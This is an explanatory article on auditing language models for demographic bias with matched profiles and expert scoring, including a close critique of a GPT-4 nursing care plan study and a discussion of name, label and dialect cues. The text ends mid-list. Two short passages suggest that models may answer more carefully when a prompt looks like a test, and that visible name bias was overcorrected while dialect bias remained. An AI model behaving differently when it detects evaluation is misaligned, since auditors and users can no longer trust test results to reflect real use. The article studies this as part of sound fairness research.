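# Auditing language models for demographic bias with expert-scored outputs: what matched-profile studies can and cannot show

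## How a matched-profile audit with expert scoring works

A matched-profile audit tests a large language model (a program that writes text in reply to written instructions) for demographic bias. Researchers give the model cases that are identical except for the described person's sex, race, age, income or other demographic trait, and compare what it writes for each. Where the output is professional prose, such as a care plan or a discharge letter, they often ask people with professional knowledge of the task to score it. The result is the difference between the groups' average scores. Most audits with expert scoring come from health care, and others deal with hiring and lending.

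The design is older than language models. It comes from the social sciences, where researchers call it a correspondence experiment.

### The correspondence experiment

Economists can't easily tell from survey data whether employers discriminate. A survey may show that Black and White workers with the same schooling and experience fare differently, but employers see much more of an applicant than the survey records, and the gap could come from something only they see. Some researchers tried to get around this by sending pairs of trained actors, one from each group, to job interviews. Critics objected that no two people are alike in everything an employer might notice, and that the actors knew the study's purpose, which could affect their behaviour.

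In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) used fictitious résumés instead of actors. They sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. For most advertisements, they picked two stronger and two weaker résumés, then randomly assigned a distinctively African-American name to one résumé in each pair and a distinctively White name to the other. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and dropped those that people surveyed in public places in Chicago did not readily associate with the expected race. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with White names and 6.45 percent of those with African-American names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. They estimated that a White name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of work experience.

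Changing only the name supports a causal reading because chance decides which résumé gets which name. The same résumé goes out sometimes under one name and sometimes under the other, so honours, employment gaps and home addresses differ between the two groups only by chance, and those differences tend to shrink as the number of résumés grows. That leaves the name as the explanation for a difference in callbacks. In a footnote, Bertrand and Mullainathan say that the effects are, technically, effects of how a name sounds, and a name may hint at things besides race. They also acknowledge that a callback is not a job offer and that some employers may never have noticed the name.

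The gap is an average, which can hide large differences in how employers behaved. For about 88 percent of the advertisements, employers treated the two groups alike, mostly because they called nobody. About 8 percent favoured the White names and 3.5 percent the African-American ones. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports a later and much larger experiment, with more than 83,000 applications to 108 big companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, but the size of the gap varied considerably between firms. There was no significant average gap between men and women, although some firms favoured men and others women.

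This design works better with a language model than with an employer. An employer who received one résumé twice under two names would notice, so the economists had to send different résumés and rely on large samples. If a model keeps no record of earlier requests, a researcher can give it the same case under every identity, as often as they like. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point about medicine in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*. Nobody can observe what would have happened to a human patient with a different demographic background, but researchers can make that comparison directly with a model.

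In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) applied the résumé experiment to language models almost unchanged. They took 801 real applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, changing the names and pronouns to indicate each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Eight models gave hiring recommendations on a scale from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men and, in general, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. Ratings of the original applications alone could not have shown whether race and sex affected the recommendations, because the applicants in one group may have been better qualified.

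### The steps of the audit

Suppose a hospital's managers want a model to draft discharge letters, and a researcher has to find out whether the letters are equally good for women and men.

The researcher writes a vignette, a short written case, and changes only the demographic detail between versions. The first version might read: "A 58-year-old woman slipped on a step and broke a wrist. The wrist is in a cast. Write a letter with advice for the next six weeks." The second version replaces "woman" with "man". McCalla and colleagues kept the clinical part of each pair identical to the character and put every demographic detail in a header above it.

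The word "woman" or "man" is the cue, the wording that signals the group. Other audits use a name, a dialect or an earlier conversation. The choice matters, because *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that average outcomes differ between cues to the same group. Researchers who study several attributes at once usually cross them, creating a profile for every combination, so the number of profiles grows quickly. Two sexes, four age bands, two places of residence, three income levels and two levels of education make 96 profiles. The cues should also match in form. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave every version of their patient description the same slots and the same number of words, after an earlier design had confounded the patient's command of English with the form of the text.

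The model then writes the letters, normally choosing its words partly by chance. The same request therefore yields a different letter each time, and one letter per group would prove little, so the researcher in the example requests 50 letters for the woman and 50 for the man. The generation pipeline, meaning everything that produces the letters, has to stay the same for both groups. It includes the model version, the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the wording of the request, the vignette, the sampling settings, the interface and the date. In their audit of pain treatment, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) also compared identities on the same case with the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices.

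Experts rarely read all of the output because their time is limited. In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote 9,600 nursing care plans, and nurses scored 500 of them. The sample has to be random within each group, because hand-picking outputs can create a difference that the model did not. In the example, the researcher draws 20 letters for each patient.

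Two emergency physicians then read the 40 letters separately, ideally without knowing which patient each letter is for. They score each letter's completeness from 1 to 5, using a rubric that states what a letter must contain to earn each score. The researcher checks how closely the physicians agree (their inter-rater reliability), averages their scores and compares the groups. If the letters for the woman average 4.2 and those for the man 3.9, the difference is 0.3 points in the woman's favour, with a margin of error to account for chance.

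### Why free text needs expert scores

Researchers can score yes/no answers without an expert. If the researcher had asked whether the patient needs a second X-ray, a script could have counted the yeses in each group. The same is true of any answer chosen from a short list. McCalla and colleagues asked ten model configurations for a psychiatric diagnosis, sorted the answers into categories and counted them. The odds of a diagnosis of major depression were about six times as high for Black patients as for White patients with the same presentation. Researchers can see that two diagnoses differ without a psychiatrist, although they may still need one to judge which is right.

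Letters are harder to compare. Two may serve the patient equally well with hardly a sentence in common, while another two match almost word for word except that one omits the warning to come back if the fingers go numb. Bai and colleagues note that care plans vary in completeness, applicability and safety, and do not divide neatly into correct and incorrect. Counting the topics in each letter catches some of these differences. A script or an assistant can record whether a letter mentions exercises, but only someone who knows about wrists can tell if they are the wrong ones.

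Software that compares texts has not scored models' answers well. In *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026), the researchers first tried to score models' clinical advice automatically against doctors' own notes. Measures that count shared words failed because the doctors wrote tersely and used local abbreviations. Measures of similarity in meaning were also unreliable, because the models' answers were structured differently from the notes. Three board-certified clinicians then scored each answer on seven criteria instead. *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models* (2025), a review of medical summarisation, similarly reports that conventional automatic measures frequently overlook invented facts and fail to assess reasoning. Human scoring is more reliable, but it takes time from the professionals whose workload the models are meant to lighten.

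### The quantity an audit estimates

The audit estimates the mean score under cue A minus the mean score under cue B, for one generation pipeline and one panel of raters. In symbols:

Δ = mean(S | A, G, R) − mean(S | B, G, R)

Here S is the expert score, G is the pipeline and R is the panel. Each mean is taken over all the outputs the pipeline could produce under that cue. The 0.3 points in the example are an estimate of Δ from 40 letters.

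Because the definition of Δ includes G and R, Δ depends on the raters as well as the model. A new model version or another vignette changes G, and the old estimate then describes something the hospital no longer uses. A stricter pair of physicians changes R. If the physicians know that a letter is for a woman and read it more generously for that reason, Δ goes up even though the letters are equally good.

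When an audit crosses several attributes, the difference for one attribute is an average over the others. In the 96-profile design, for example, a comparison by location covers 48 urban and 48 rural patients. If the model writes better letters for rural women and worse ones for rural men, the two effects could cancel, as the preferences of different firms did in the experiment by Kline and colleagues. Δ can therefore be near zero even when there are real differences within the groups.

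### Counterfactual fairness and the swapped word

Many audits appeal to counterfactual fairness, which *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defined mathematically. Under this definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Testing this requires a causal model, a set of equations for what depends on what. The auditor changes the person's group in the model, lets everything that group membership causes change with it, holds the other background factors fixed, and checks whether the probability of each decision stays the same. In the paper's car insurance example, people of one race are more likely to drive red cars but drive no worse than anyone else, and aggressive drivers of every race also prefer red. An insurer who sets prices by car colour fails the test even without using race, because the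 same driver, in another racial group, might have had a car of another colour and paid less.

Swapping a word in a prompt is a narrower test. Changing the woman with the broken wrist to a man replaces the noun but leaves out any differences in work and medical history that would have followed had she been born male. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018), a study of software that flags abusive comments, calls this narrower property counterfactual token fairness, a token being a word or piece of a word. One such program rated "Some people are gay" 98 percent likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2 percent. Bellibatlu and colleagues make the same distinction for clinical audits, where swapping a descriptor tests whether the output stays the same when that string changes, which is less than testing a causal counterfactual.

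McCalla and colleagues, by contrast, say their matched pairs operationalize counterfactual fairness. The narrower description is safer because, as Gaebler and colleagues explain, a system that deletes names and pronouns before rating an application will pass any audit that swaps only names and pronouns. It may still treat the groups differently based on other details in the file.

### Four claims that reports often merge

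Reports of these audits tend to draw much broader conclusions than a difference in scores. Bai and colleagues, for example, made four claims that need different evidence: GPT-4's care plans differed, the differences were bias, they came from inequities "learned from the model's training data", and language models reproduce such biases. They list testing only one model on one scenario as a limitation.

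The audit is best suited to showing that the cue changed the output, but even this requires a comparison with edits that should not matter. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical examination questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 percent of them. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed its answer in 14.1 percent, a statistically indistinguishable rate. These figures give no reason to conclude that the model was especially sensitive to gender. When experts score the outputs, a gap in scores reflects a gap in the letters only if the raters held both groups' letters to the same standard.

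Whether a difference is unfair depends on the facts of the case. A broken wrist after a minor fall can be a sign of osteoporosis, which is more common in women after menopause. If the woman's letters score higher because they suggest a bone scan, a physician might defend some or all of the difference. Yang and colleagues say that their method measures sensitivity, not whether that sensitivity is appropriate. Garg and colleagues don't require equal treatment for some pairs, such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", because only the first is a common insult.

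An audit of finished outputs cannot show whether the training data caused a bias, because it varies nothing about how the model was made. McCalla and colleagues concede that their design cannot show why a model responded to the demographic change. Training text is one plausible source. Another is the later tuning in which developers train a model towards desirable answers. Gaebler and colleagues point out that this tuning may leave traces of bias that are hard to predict. Researchers could begin to separate the two sources by auditing the same model before and after tuning, or by auditing models that differ only in their training text.

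There is little reason to assume that a result carries over to other models or settings. Gaebler and colleagues cite hiring studies that found gaps in the opposite direction to theirs, and Young and Matthews found that models differed far more from one another than any one model did between patients. Even the way a model is asked can matter in one field and not in another. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, followed up on a report that models favoured minority applicants for charitable aid when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. They found no such reversal in hiring, lending or medical triage.

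## A worked case: GPT-4 nursing care plans scored by nurses

In December 2025, Bai and colleagues, a team led from Wuhan University's School of Nursing, published an audit of nursing care plans in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. They tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 plans different care for the same patient depending on sex, age, income, education and place of residence. Most earlier studies of bias in medical AI had concentrated on race, ethnicity and sex. The audit covered every step from vignette to expert scores, but some of its conclusions do not match the figures it reports.

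### One patient in 96 versions

In the vignette, a heart patient needs an intravenous infusion. The nurse cannot find a vein and fails to insert the needle, and the patient becomes distressed and insults the nurse. Bai and colleagues wrote the case themselves instead of taking one from hospital records, partly for privacy and partly so that only the patient's description would vary. A panel of senior nurses checked that it was realistic. A care plan for this patient has to address both the difficult veins and the abuse of the nurse, and a model could give more weight to either.

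The 96 profiles covered every combination of the five traits. The age bands were 18 to 29, 30 to 49, 50 to 64, and 65 or over, and higher education meant at least a bachelor's degree. One profile was a 28-year-old man with a high income and a bachelor's degree who lived in a city. The article defines a low income as one in the bottom quarter "of the sample distribution", which is puzzling because invented patients have no income distribution.

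On 29 and 30 August 2025, the researchers sent GPT-4 each of the 96 prompts 100 times and collected 9,600 care plans. They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to 0.7.

Bai and colleagues say they repeated each prompt 100 times to reduce "potential bias from prompt phrasing". Repetition can't do that, because all 100 requests for a profile used the same words. It shows how much the plans vary by chance and makes the average for that one wording more precise. If the prompt had asked for a plan to calm the patient, for example, the differences between groups might have grown or disappeared, and the 100 repetitions can't show which. The researchers could have tested the effect of wording with the same number of plans by writing the request in ten ways and sending each version ten times.

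### What the plans contained

Two researchers read about 1,000 of the plans and sorted their contents into eight themes. They then went through all 9,600 plans and recorded which themes each one contained, settling disagreements by discussion. The article's main text does not report how often they disagreed.

The table shows how common each theme was and the group differences for which the text gives an adjusted figure. The adjusted figures are relative risks, so a value of 0.90 means that the theme appeared 90% as often in one group's plans as in the other's, after adjustment for the other four traits.

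| Theme | Share of plans | Adjusted relative risks |
|---|---|---|
| Communication and education | 99.98% | no significant differences |
| Emotional support and stress management | 99.97% | no significant differences |
| Technical support and IV management | 91.69% | none given in the text |
| Safety management with risk control | 89.31% | women 0.90 |
| Family support | 72.81% | elderly 1.62, rural 1.23, less educated 1.10 |
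| Environmental adjustment | 68.42% | women 1.14, low income 0.90 (against high) |
| Pain and medication management | 47.85% | elderly 1.33 |
| Nurse training and event analysis | 39.32% | women 0.86, elderly 0.78, rural 0.78 |

Half the plans were for women and half for men, so the relative risks for sex can be converted into percentages. Safety management appeared in about 94 percent of the men's plans and 85 percent of the women's. By the same calculation, family support appeared in about 80 percent of rural patients' plans and 65 percent of urban patients'. With 9,600 plans, gaps this large are very unlikely to come from random variation in the model's wording.

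The rates of the two most common themes could hardly have differed between groups, because only two of the 9,600 plans lacked communication and education and only three lacked emotional support. The coding recorded only whether a theme was present, so one sentence about the family counted the same as a page of advice. GPT-4 may have written much more emotional support for some patients than for others without changing these figures.

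It is often unclear which group did better. Involving the family may help an elderly patient, or it may mean treating a capable adult as a dependant. Nurse training concerns what the staff should do after the incident, and arguably doesn't belong in a patient's care plan. Bai and colleagues nevertheless describe the differences as an inequitable allocation of core nursing themes. The expert scores were meant to add a judgement of quality.

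### How two nurses scored 500 plans

The researchers drew about five plans at random from each of the 96 profiles, 500 in all. Two registered nurses from the cardiology department of Renmin Hospital in Wuhan then scored each plan from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) on safety, clinical applicability and completeness. Both had worked with cardiac inpatients for more than 15 years, and neither was paid for the scoring. They used a manual that described what each score meant, and practised together before they began. The final score was the average of the nurses' two scores, but if those differed by two points or more, a third senior expert decided.

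The main text does not state whether the nurses could see the profile behind each plan, whether the plans themselves mentioned the patient's sex or income, or what the two theme coders knew. The nurses and coders may have been blinded to the patients' groups, since researchers sometimes blind raters without reporting it. But the omission weakens the scores as evidence, because knowing a patient's group can sway a rater. The article also does not say whether the two nurses belonged to the panel that had checked the vignette, where they might have learned something about the study's purpose.

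The two nurses agreed closely in their scores. Bai and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.81 for completeness, 0.77 for applicability and 0.76 for safety, and the intraclass correlations were almost identical. This agreement doesn't rule out bias in the scores, because both nurses could have been biased in the same way for or against a group.

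The nurses rated the plans highly, with an overall mean of 4.47 and means of 4.55 for safety, 4.49 for completeness and 4.37 for applicability. They also reported no significant hallucinations (invented facts).

The researchers fitted a linear regression for each of the three qualities to estimate the gap in points associated with each trait while holding the other four constant. The table gives all 24 gaps, with an asterisk marking those reported as statistically significant.

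| Comparison | Completeness | Applicability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male against female | +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.34* |
| 18–29 against 30–49 | −0.09 | −0.12* | +0.09 |
| 50–64 against 30–49 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| 65 and over against 30–49 | +0.10 | −0.09 | −0.03 |
| Urban against rural | +0.22* | +0.14* | −0.09* |
| Higher against lower education | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Low against middle income | +0.33* | +0.18* | −0.02 |
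| High against middle income | +0.01 | −0.04 | −0.02 |

The two largest gaps are in safety, where men's plans scored higher than women's (95 percent confidence interval for the difference 0.26 to 0.42), and in completeness, where low-income patients' plans scored higher than middle-income patients' (0.23 to 0.43). In both cases the averages are roughly 4.7 and 4.4. The safety gap of 0.34 is what we would see if both nurses had taken one extra point off about a third of the women's plans. That is a substantial difference for this data, since the safety scores have a standard deviation of only 0.47.

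The urban gap on safety is much weaker evidence. Its P value is 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the text gives its confidence interval as −0.17 to −0.01. The article's table omits the minus sign from the upper limit, and an interval ending at 0.01 would include zero, making the result non-significant. Minus signs are also missing from the intervals for young adults' applicability and for high-income patients. It is also unclear whether the multiple-testing correction that Bai and colleagues describe for the themes covers these 24 comparisons.

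The scores for the three qualities seem to have been almost unrelated, so a plan that scored well on safety was probably no more likely than another to score well on completeness. Each quality has a standard deviation of about 0.47. If the three were unrelated, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.27, and the article reports 0.26. The figure would have been larger if the nurses had tended to mark a good plan up on everything. A single quality score is therefore a poor guide to the results, because averaging the three qualities shrinks the men's lead from 0.34 to about 0.12.

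### How the researchers interpret the results

Bai and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 "systematically reproduces complex sociodemographic biases" in both the themes and the quality of its care plans. They call the scores paradoxical because experts rated the plans for socially advantaged groups as less safe, while the plans for low-income patients included fewer themes but scored higher for applicability and completeness.

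The researchers suggest that GPT-4 tends to write plans dense with themes for advantaged patients, and that the added complexity leaves more room for error, which could lower the safety scores. They suggest that it writes shorter plans of direct instructions for disadvantaged patients. They compare this to paternalistic communication, in which a clinician tells patients what to do without explaining why because the clinician assumes they would not understand. The nurses may have found these focused plans easier to apply and more complete.

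They therefore advise against using models like GPT-4 to write care plans without human review. The limitations they list are that the audit used one model, one scenario and simulated patients, that it left out race, ethnicity and disability, and that expert ratings are subjective. They do not list the single wording of the prompt or the question of what the nurses knew about the patients.

### Comparing the conclusions with the scores

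The claim that advantaged groups received less safe plans rests on one comparison, the urban gap of 0.09. Plans for high-income patients scored 0.02 lower on safety than plans for middle-income patients, and plans for patients with more education scored 0.02 lower than plans for those with less. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The largest safety gap, nearly four times the urban one, favours men, whom most accounts of health care inequality would count as the advantaged group. The results section reports this gap, but the abstract and the discussion of the expert scores do not mention it.

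Safety is also where the themes and the scores agree best. Women's plans less often contained safety management, and the nurses gave them lower marks for safety. But most of the gap in marks must come from something else in the plans or from the way the nurses read them. Women's plans lacked the theme only about 9 percentage points more often than men's. If the scored plans resembled the rest, each plan without the theme would have had to lose about 3.6 points to produce the average gap of 0.34. The scale spans only four points, and the scores vary far too little for losses of that size. This doesn't settle whether a difference by sex could be justified in this case.

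The income results are harder to reconcile. According to the discussion section, low-income patients were less likely to receive family support and environmental adjustment, though the written results give an adjusted figure only for environmental adjustment. Yet the nurses scored these patients' plans as the most complete. A short, direct plan may well be easier to apply, but that doesn't explain why plans that more often left out these themes scored higher for completeness. The nurses may have judged completeness by how thoroughly a plan covered the immediate problem, in which case theme counts and completeness scores measure different things.

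The explanation also depends on the length of the plans, which the published article does not report but an earlier version does. The team submitted that version, *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality of LLM-Generated Nursing Care* (2025), in May 2025, three months before GPT-4 wrote the published plans. It used the same number of profiles and tests but had no expert scores. Instead, it compared the length of the plans and counted physiological and psychological nursing terms. Urban, highly educated and high-income patients received shorter plans, the reverse of what the later explanation requires. Women's plans were shorter than men's and contained fewer physiological terms.

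These differences in length were small. The abstract reports t statistics of about 5 for sex and for residence across 9,600 plans, which corresponds to roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. The prompt may also have changed between the two versions, so we can't infer what the second set of plans looked like from the first. Still, the conclusion reversed. In May, Bai and colleagues warned that historically privileged groups were receiving "disproportionately fewer clinical interventions". In the published article, they warn of under-resourced care for people who are already vulnerable. Counting the words in the published study's 9,600 plans would test the explanation directly, and the researchers offer the data on request.

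The results by residence don't fit a simple account either. The paper's discussion section describes urban patients' plans as often richer in themes, but the text quantifies only two differences by residence, with urban patients receiving more nurse training and less family support. Their plans scored higher on completeness and applicability and slightly lower on safety. Seven gaps in the whole table are marked as significant. Three favour the group usually considered better off, three favour the worse-off group, and one is between young and middle-aged adults. Education made no detectable difference to any score. The results are more consistent with several separate effects than with a single tendency to favour or neglect disadvantaged patients.

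The regressions average each gap over the other traits, so they cannot show how the effects combine, and about five scored plans per profile is little data for a more detailed analysis. The safety gap between men and women might be the same at every age, or it might come mainly from elderly patients. Knowing this would help a hospital decide which plans to check most carefully.

No published critique seems to have raised these points. In November 2026, the journal's list of works citing *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality* contained eight journal articles and one book, and none was titled as a comment or reply. One of the articles, *Decision-Architecture Dependence and Patient-Gender-Conditioned Allocation* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), is another nursing audit. It cites research on care plans as evidence that demographic information can affect what models write.

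Li and colleagues found a more lopsided result but drew more limited conclusions from it. They asked three models to choose between a male and a female nurse with equal qualifications for tasks involving intimate care. In 108 matched pairs, changing the patient from a woman to a man switched the choice from the female nurse to the male 57 times and never from the male to the female. They did not call this unfair, because privacy or a patient's wishes might justify it. They treated associations learned from training data as one possible explanation but said their audit had not identified the cause.

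## How the demographic group is signalled

A model can respond to a patient's demographic group only through the cue that signals it in the vignette's text. Every kind of cue also carries other information, and a difference in scores may come from that information instead of the group.

### Information equivalence

Survey researchers met this problem before anyone audited language models. They often describe an invented scenario, change one detail at random and compare people's answers. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, set out the condition under which the comparison isolates that detail. People who read the two versions must hold the same beliefs about the background, meaning everything in the scenario that the detail would not itself alter. In symbols:

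B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

Suppose a researcher signals race by naming a patient with a broken wrist Emily in one version of a profile and Lakisha in the other. If readers assume that Lakisha is poorer, their beliefs about the patient's background differ between the versions, and the comparison mixes the effect of race with that of income. Randomly assigning readers to versions doesn't solve this, because everyone who reads about Lakisha gets the same hint.

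Dafoe and colleagues tested the condition on 3,080 Americans, who read about a country building nuclear weapons. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. The researchers then asked about ten background features, such as the country's region, religion and trade with the United States. These questions were placebo tests, because the answers would not differ if the two versions were equivalent. In the plainest version of the scenario, the answers differed on all ten features. People who read about a democracy pictured a richer, whiter and more Christian country.

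Adding facts to the scenario only partly solved the problem. When the researchers described the country's alliances, trade and military strength, the differences shrank on those points and closely related ones, but people still made different guesses about region and religion. A story in which chance decided whether the country was a democracy worked best. In it, an officer shot the president, who either died, and the army took power, or survived, and the country remained a democracy. Such a story is hard to write about race, because no chance event determines a person's race independently of everything else in their life.

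The researchers found the same pattern with names. In a smaller experiment on welfare applicants with names such as Emily and Latoya, stating how the applicant had been assessed as a worker reduced the differences in what people assumed about work history and criminal record. People still guessed differently, depending on the name, about childhood poverty and whether the applicant would soon have another child.

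A language model has learned which words tend to occur together, though it may not hold beliefs the way a survey respondent does. A name that often appears near descriptions of poverty could change a care plan because of that association.

### What else a name suggests

Auditors want names that readers reliably connect with a group. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 people which race they associated with names from New York birth records, which also give the mother's education. About 92 percent of the children with each of the names DaQuan and Jabari have Black mothers, but 13 percent of the mothers who chose DaQuan had attended college, compared with 57 percent of those who chose Jabari. Respondents identified the names favoured by the least educated Black mothers as Black 91.8 percent of the time, and those favoured by the most educated only 59.5 percent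 of the time. An auditor who picks the names that signal race most clearly will therefore tend to pick names that also signal little schooling.

Surnames affect the signal too. Respondents read a Black first name as Black 82.5 percent of the time when it was paired with a typically Black surname and 66.5 percent of the time when it was paired with a typically White one.

People infer social class from racially distinctive names. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports five surveys with 11,530 respondents, in which Americans attributed less education, lower incomes and a lower social class to people with Black and Hispanic names than to people with White names. In one survey that stated the person's degree, respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class, and the gap narrowed considerably only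 when the degree came from an Ivy League university. Stating a patient's education in the vignette is therefore unlikely to cancel what the name suggests about class.

Besides the demographic group, a name can signal class and other traits. In *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, Elder and Hayes (2023) collected ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics, and the ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and gender. Johfre tested 228 American names in a study published in *Sociological Science* and found that most strongly signal age, and that people much more often take older-sounding names to be White than Black. This matters in a medical audit because the right treatment can depend on age. Birth records are a poor guide to the age a name signals, because the age people guess often differs from the actual average age of people with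 that name.

Few audits of language models check what the names they use suggest to people. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) includes such a check for its test of hiring, lending and medical triage decisions, in which profiles differ only in the name. The researchers used 30 names, five for each combination of two sexes and three racial groups, and asked ten volunteers to rate each name without a profile. The volunteers identified the intended race every time and the intended sex 97 percent of the time. They also judged Black names to be of lower status in 56 percent of ratings and White names in none. On a familiarity scale, Black names averaged 3.0 and the other two groups just under 4. The volunteers took people with Hispanic names to be foreign-born in 95 percent of ratings, but never people with Black or White names. The researchers therefore do not interpret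 any result for the Hispanic names as an effect of race.

The researchers asked four models questions similar to those they had asked volunteers. All four models identified the intended race of every name, but their class ratings differed. One rated 93 percent of the Black names as lower status, while another rated none of them that way. A name can therefore signal class to one model and not to another, and a survey of people can't show which models will pick up the signal. The survey also had few volunteers, all recruited personally by the researchers.

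Ease of pronunciation is another possible confound. In hiring, the models scored White men's names lowest wherever a group difference was statistically significant. The volunteers found Black names easiest to pronounce and White men's names second hardest of the six sets, so pronunciation could help explain the low scores. Morla and colleagues had expected White names to be the easiest. Removing everyone named Schroeder, the surname of the hardest name, gave weak evidence against this explanation, because the low scores for White men persisted in three of four comparisons and became more pronounced in two.

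### Whether the class signal matters

Some researchers think the design works despite these associations. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred class from the names on the résumés they were sent. In *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names*, Butler and Homola (2017) defended using such names on similar grounds, based on an audit study in which the people tested did not seem to react to signals of class.

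Crabtree and colleagues leave open whether names should be matched on perceived class, because the answer depends on what a researcher wants to know. If people treat Black applicants worse partly because they assume that Black applicants are poor, that assumption is part of how racial discrimination works, and holding class constant would hide it. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of race apart from class needs names that people associate with the same class. For a hospital deciding whether to use a model, worse letters for patients called Lakisha are a problem whether the model is responding to race, class or both. In that case, the audit report should describe the finding as an effect of the names used.

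A model may also associate a name with class without acting on it. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight models with ten elite Chilean surnames, ten common ones, and ten that were rare but not elite, to separate status from unfamiliarity. When asked to divide 100 points among levels of university prestige and types of secondary school, all eight models gave the elite surnames more high-status points than the rare ones. But when identical applications carried an elite or a common surname, five models scored them equally to within a tenth of a standard deviation, and the other three showed no consistent preference for elite surnames. Models with stronger associations did not reliably show larger gaps in scores, although eight models are too few to rule out a connection. Asking a model what a name suggests can therefore reveal a possible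 confound, but cannot show whether it caused a difference in scores.

### Explicit labels

A label such as "a Black woman" leaves no doubt about the group and brings in fewer accidental associations than a name. But people usually mention a fact because it matters, so a label can imply that the group is relevant. Clinicians routinely give a patient's age and sex, so "a 58-year-old woman" is unremarkable. "A low-income 58-year-old woman with a broken wrist" reads as a request to take her income into account, and a model trained on human writing may respond with advice about cheap clinics. The audit then measures the effect of pointing out the patient's income, which could be much larger than the effect of merely having it on file.

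Labels can also hide a difference in how a model treats groups. Developers train models not to discriminate, and that training is most likely to take effect when the prompt states a person's race. The model may then answer more carefully than it would if the prompt only implied race, particularly if the wording makes the prompt look like a test.

The label is still the right cue when the real system will receive one. If the hospital's records have a field for sex, the discharge-letter model will receive "female" for every woman, and the audit should present it in the same form. A label is a less realistic cue for poverty, because few hospitals would send a model a sentence saying that the patient is poor.

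### Dialect and indirect markers

Researchers who signal the group through dialect rewrite the text instead of adding to it. A patient who writes "I have had unexplained weight loss" in standard English might write "I done had unexplained weight loss" in African American Vernacular English. The facts stay the same, but the grammar, vocabulary and apparent formality change. Dialect is also an imprecise signal of race, since many Black Americans do not speak African American Vernacular English and some of its speakers are not Black.

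Names and dialect can give opposite results. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about short texts, including whether the person described was hireable. Swapping a White name for a Black one raised the share of yes answers in all 19 models, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. In a separate experiment with 15 short introductions, changing standard English to African American English lowered the share in all 19 models, by an average of 30.5 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected the most noticeable bias, a lower score for Lakisha than for Emily, while leaving the response to dialect largely unchanged. Someone who audited these models using only names would conclude that they favour Black applicants.

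The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. They used different texts, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The lower scores for dialect could also be partly a response to informality. Törnberg points out that the dialect has its own rules and that there is no linguistic reason to think its speakers less educated. This matters to whether the lower scores are fair, but it doesn't show whether the models would also have marked down informal standard English.

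Indirect markers can identify a group even when a résumé has no name. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 anonymous résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and two sexes. The models they tested could identify ethnicity and sex from these details with high accuracy. Languages were almost enough on their own to identify ethnicity, while hobbies and activities revealed sex. Across 18 models, résumés with markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men tended to do best. The researchers excluded jobs that required a particular language, but an employer may still value an extra one, so listing a language can signal a skill as well as an ethnicity.

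Tan and colleagues also needed a neutral résumé for comparison. They left out the extra section because nearly any hobby or language suggests some kind of person, but this meant the neutral résumé contained less information. In the Chilean study, one model gave applications lower scores with any kind of surname than without one. Comparing two groups that have the same kind of cue avoids this problem, because both versions then contain a name or a list of hobbies.

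### The same group under four cues

All this suggests that audits of one model could disagree merely because they used different cues. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues tested this with 14.8 million prompts. They asked LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2 for advice on whether to see a doctor, what salary to ask for and whether an employer or someone else had broken the law. They chose cases in which the right answer does not depend on race or sex, and had the models reply with only yes, no or a number.

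Each request went out without a cue and with cues of four types:

- a stored note giving the user's first name, taken from one of three lists of 200 names
- a stored note stating the user's race, sex or both
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group, taken from one of two datasets
- for race only, a translation of the request into African American Vernacular English, which a native speaker checked

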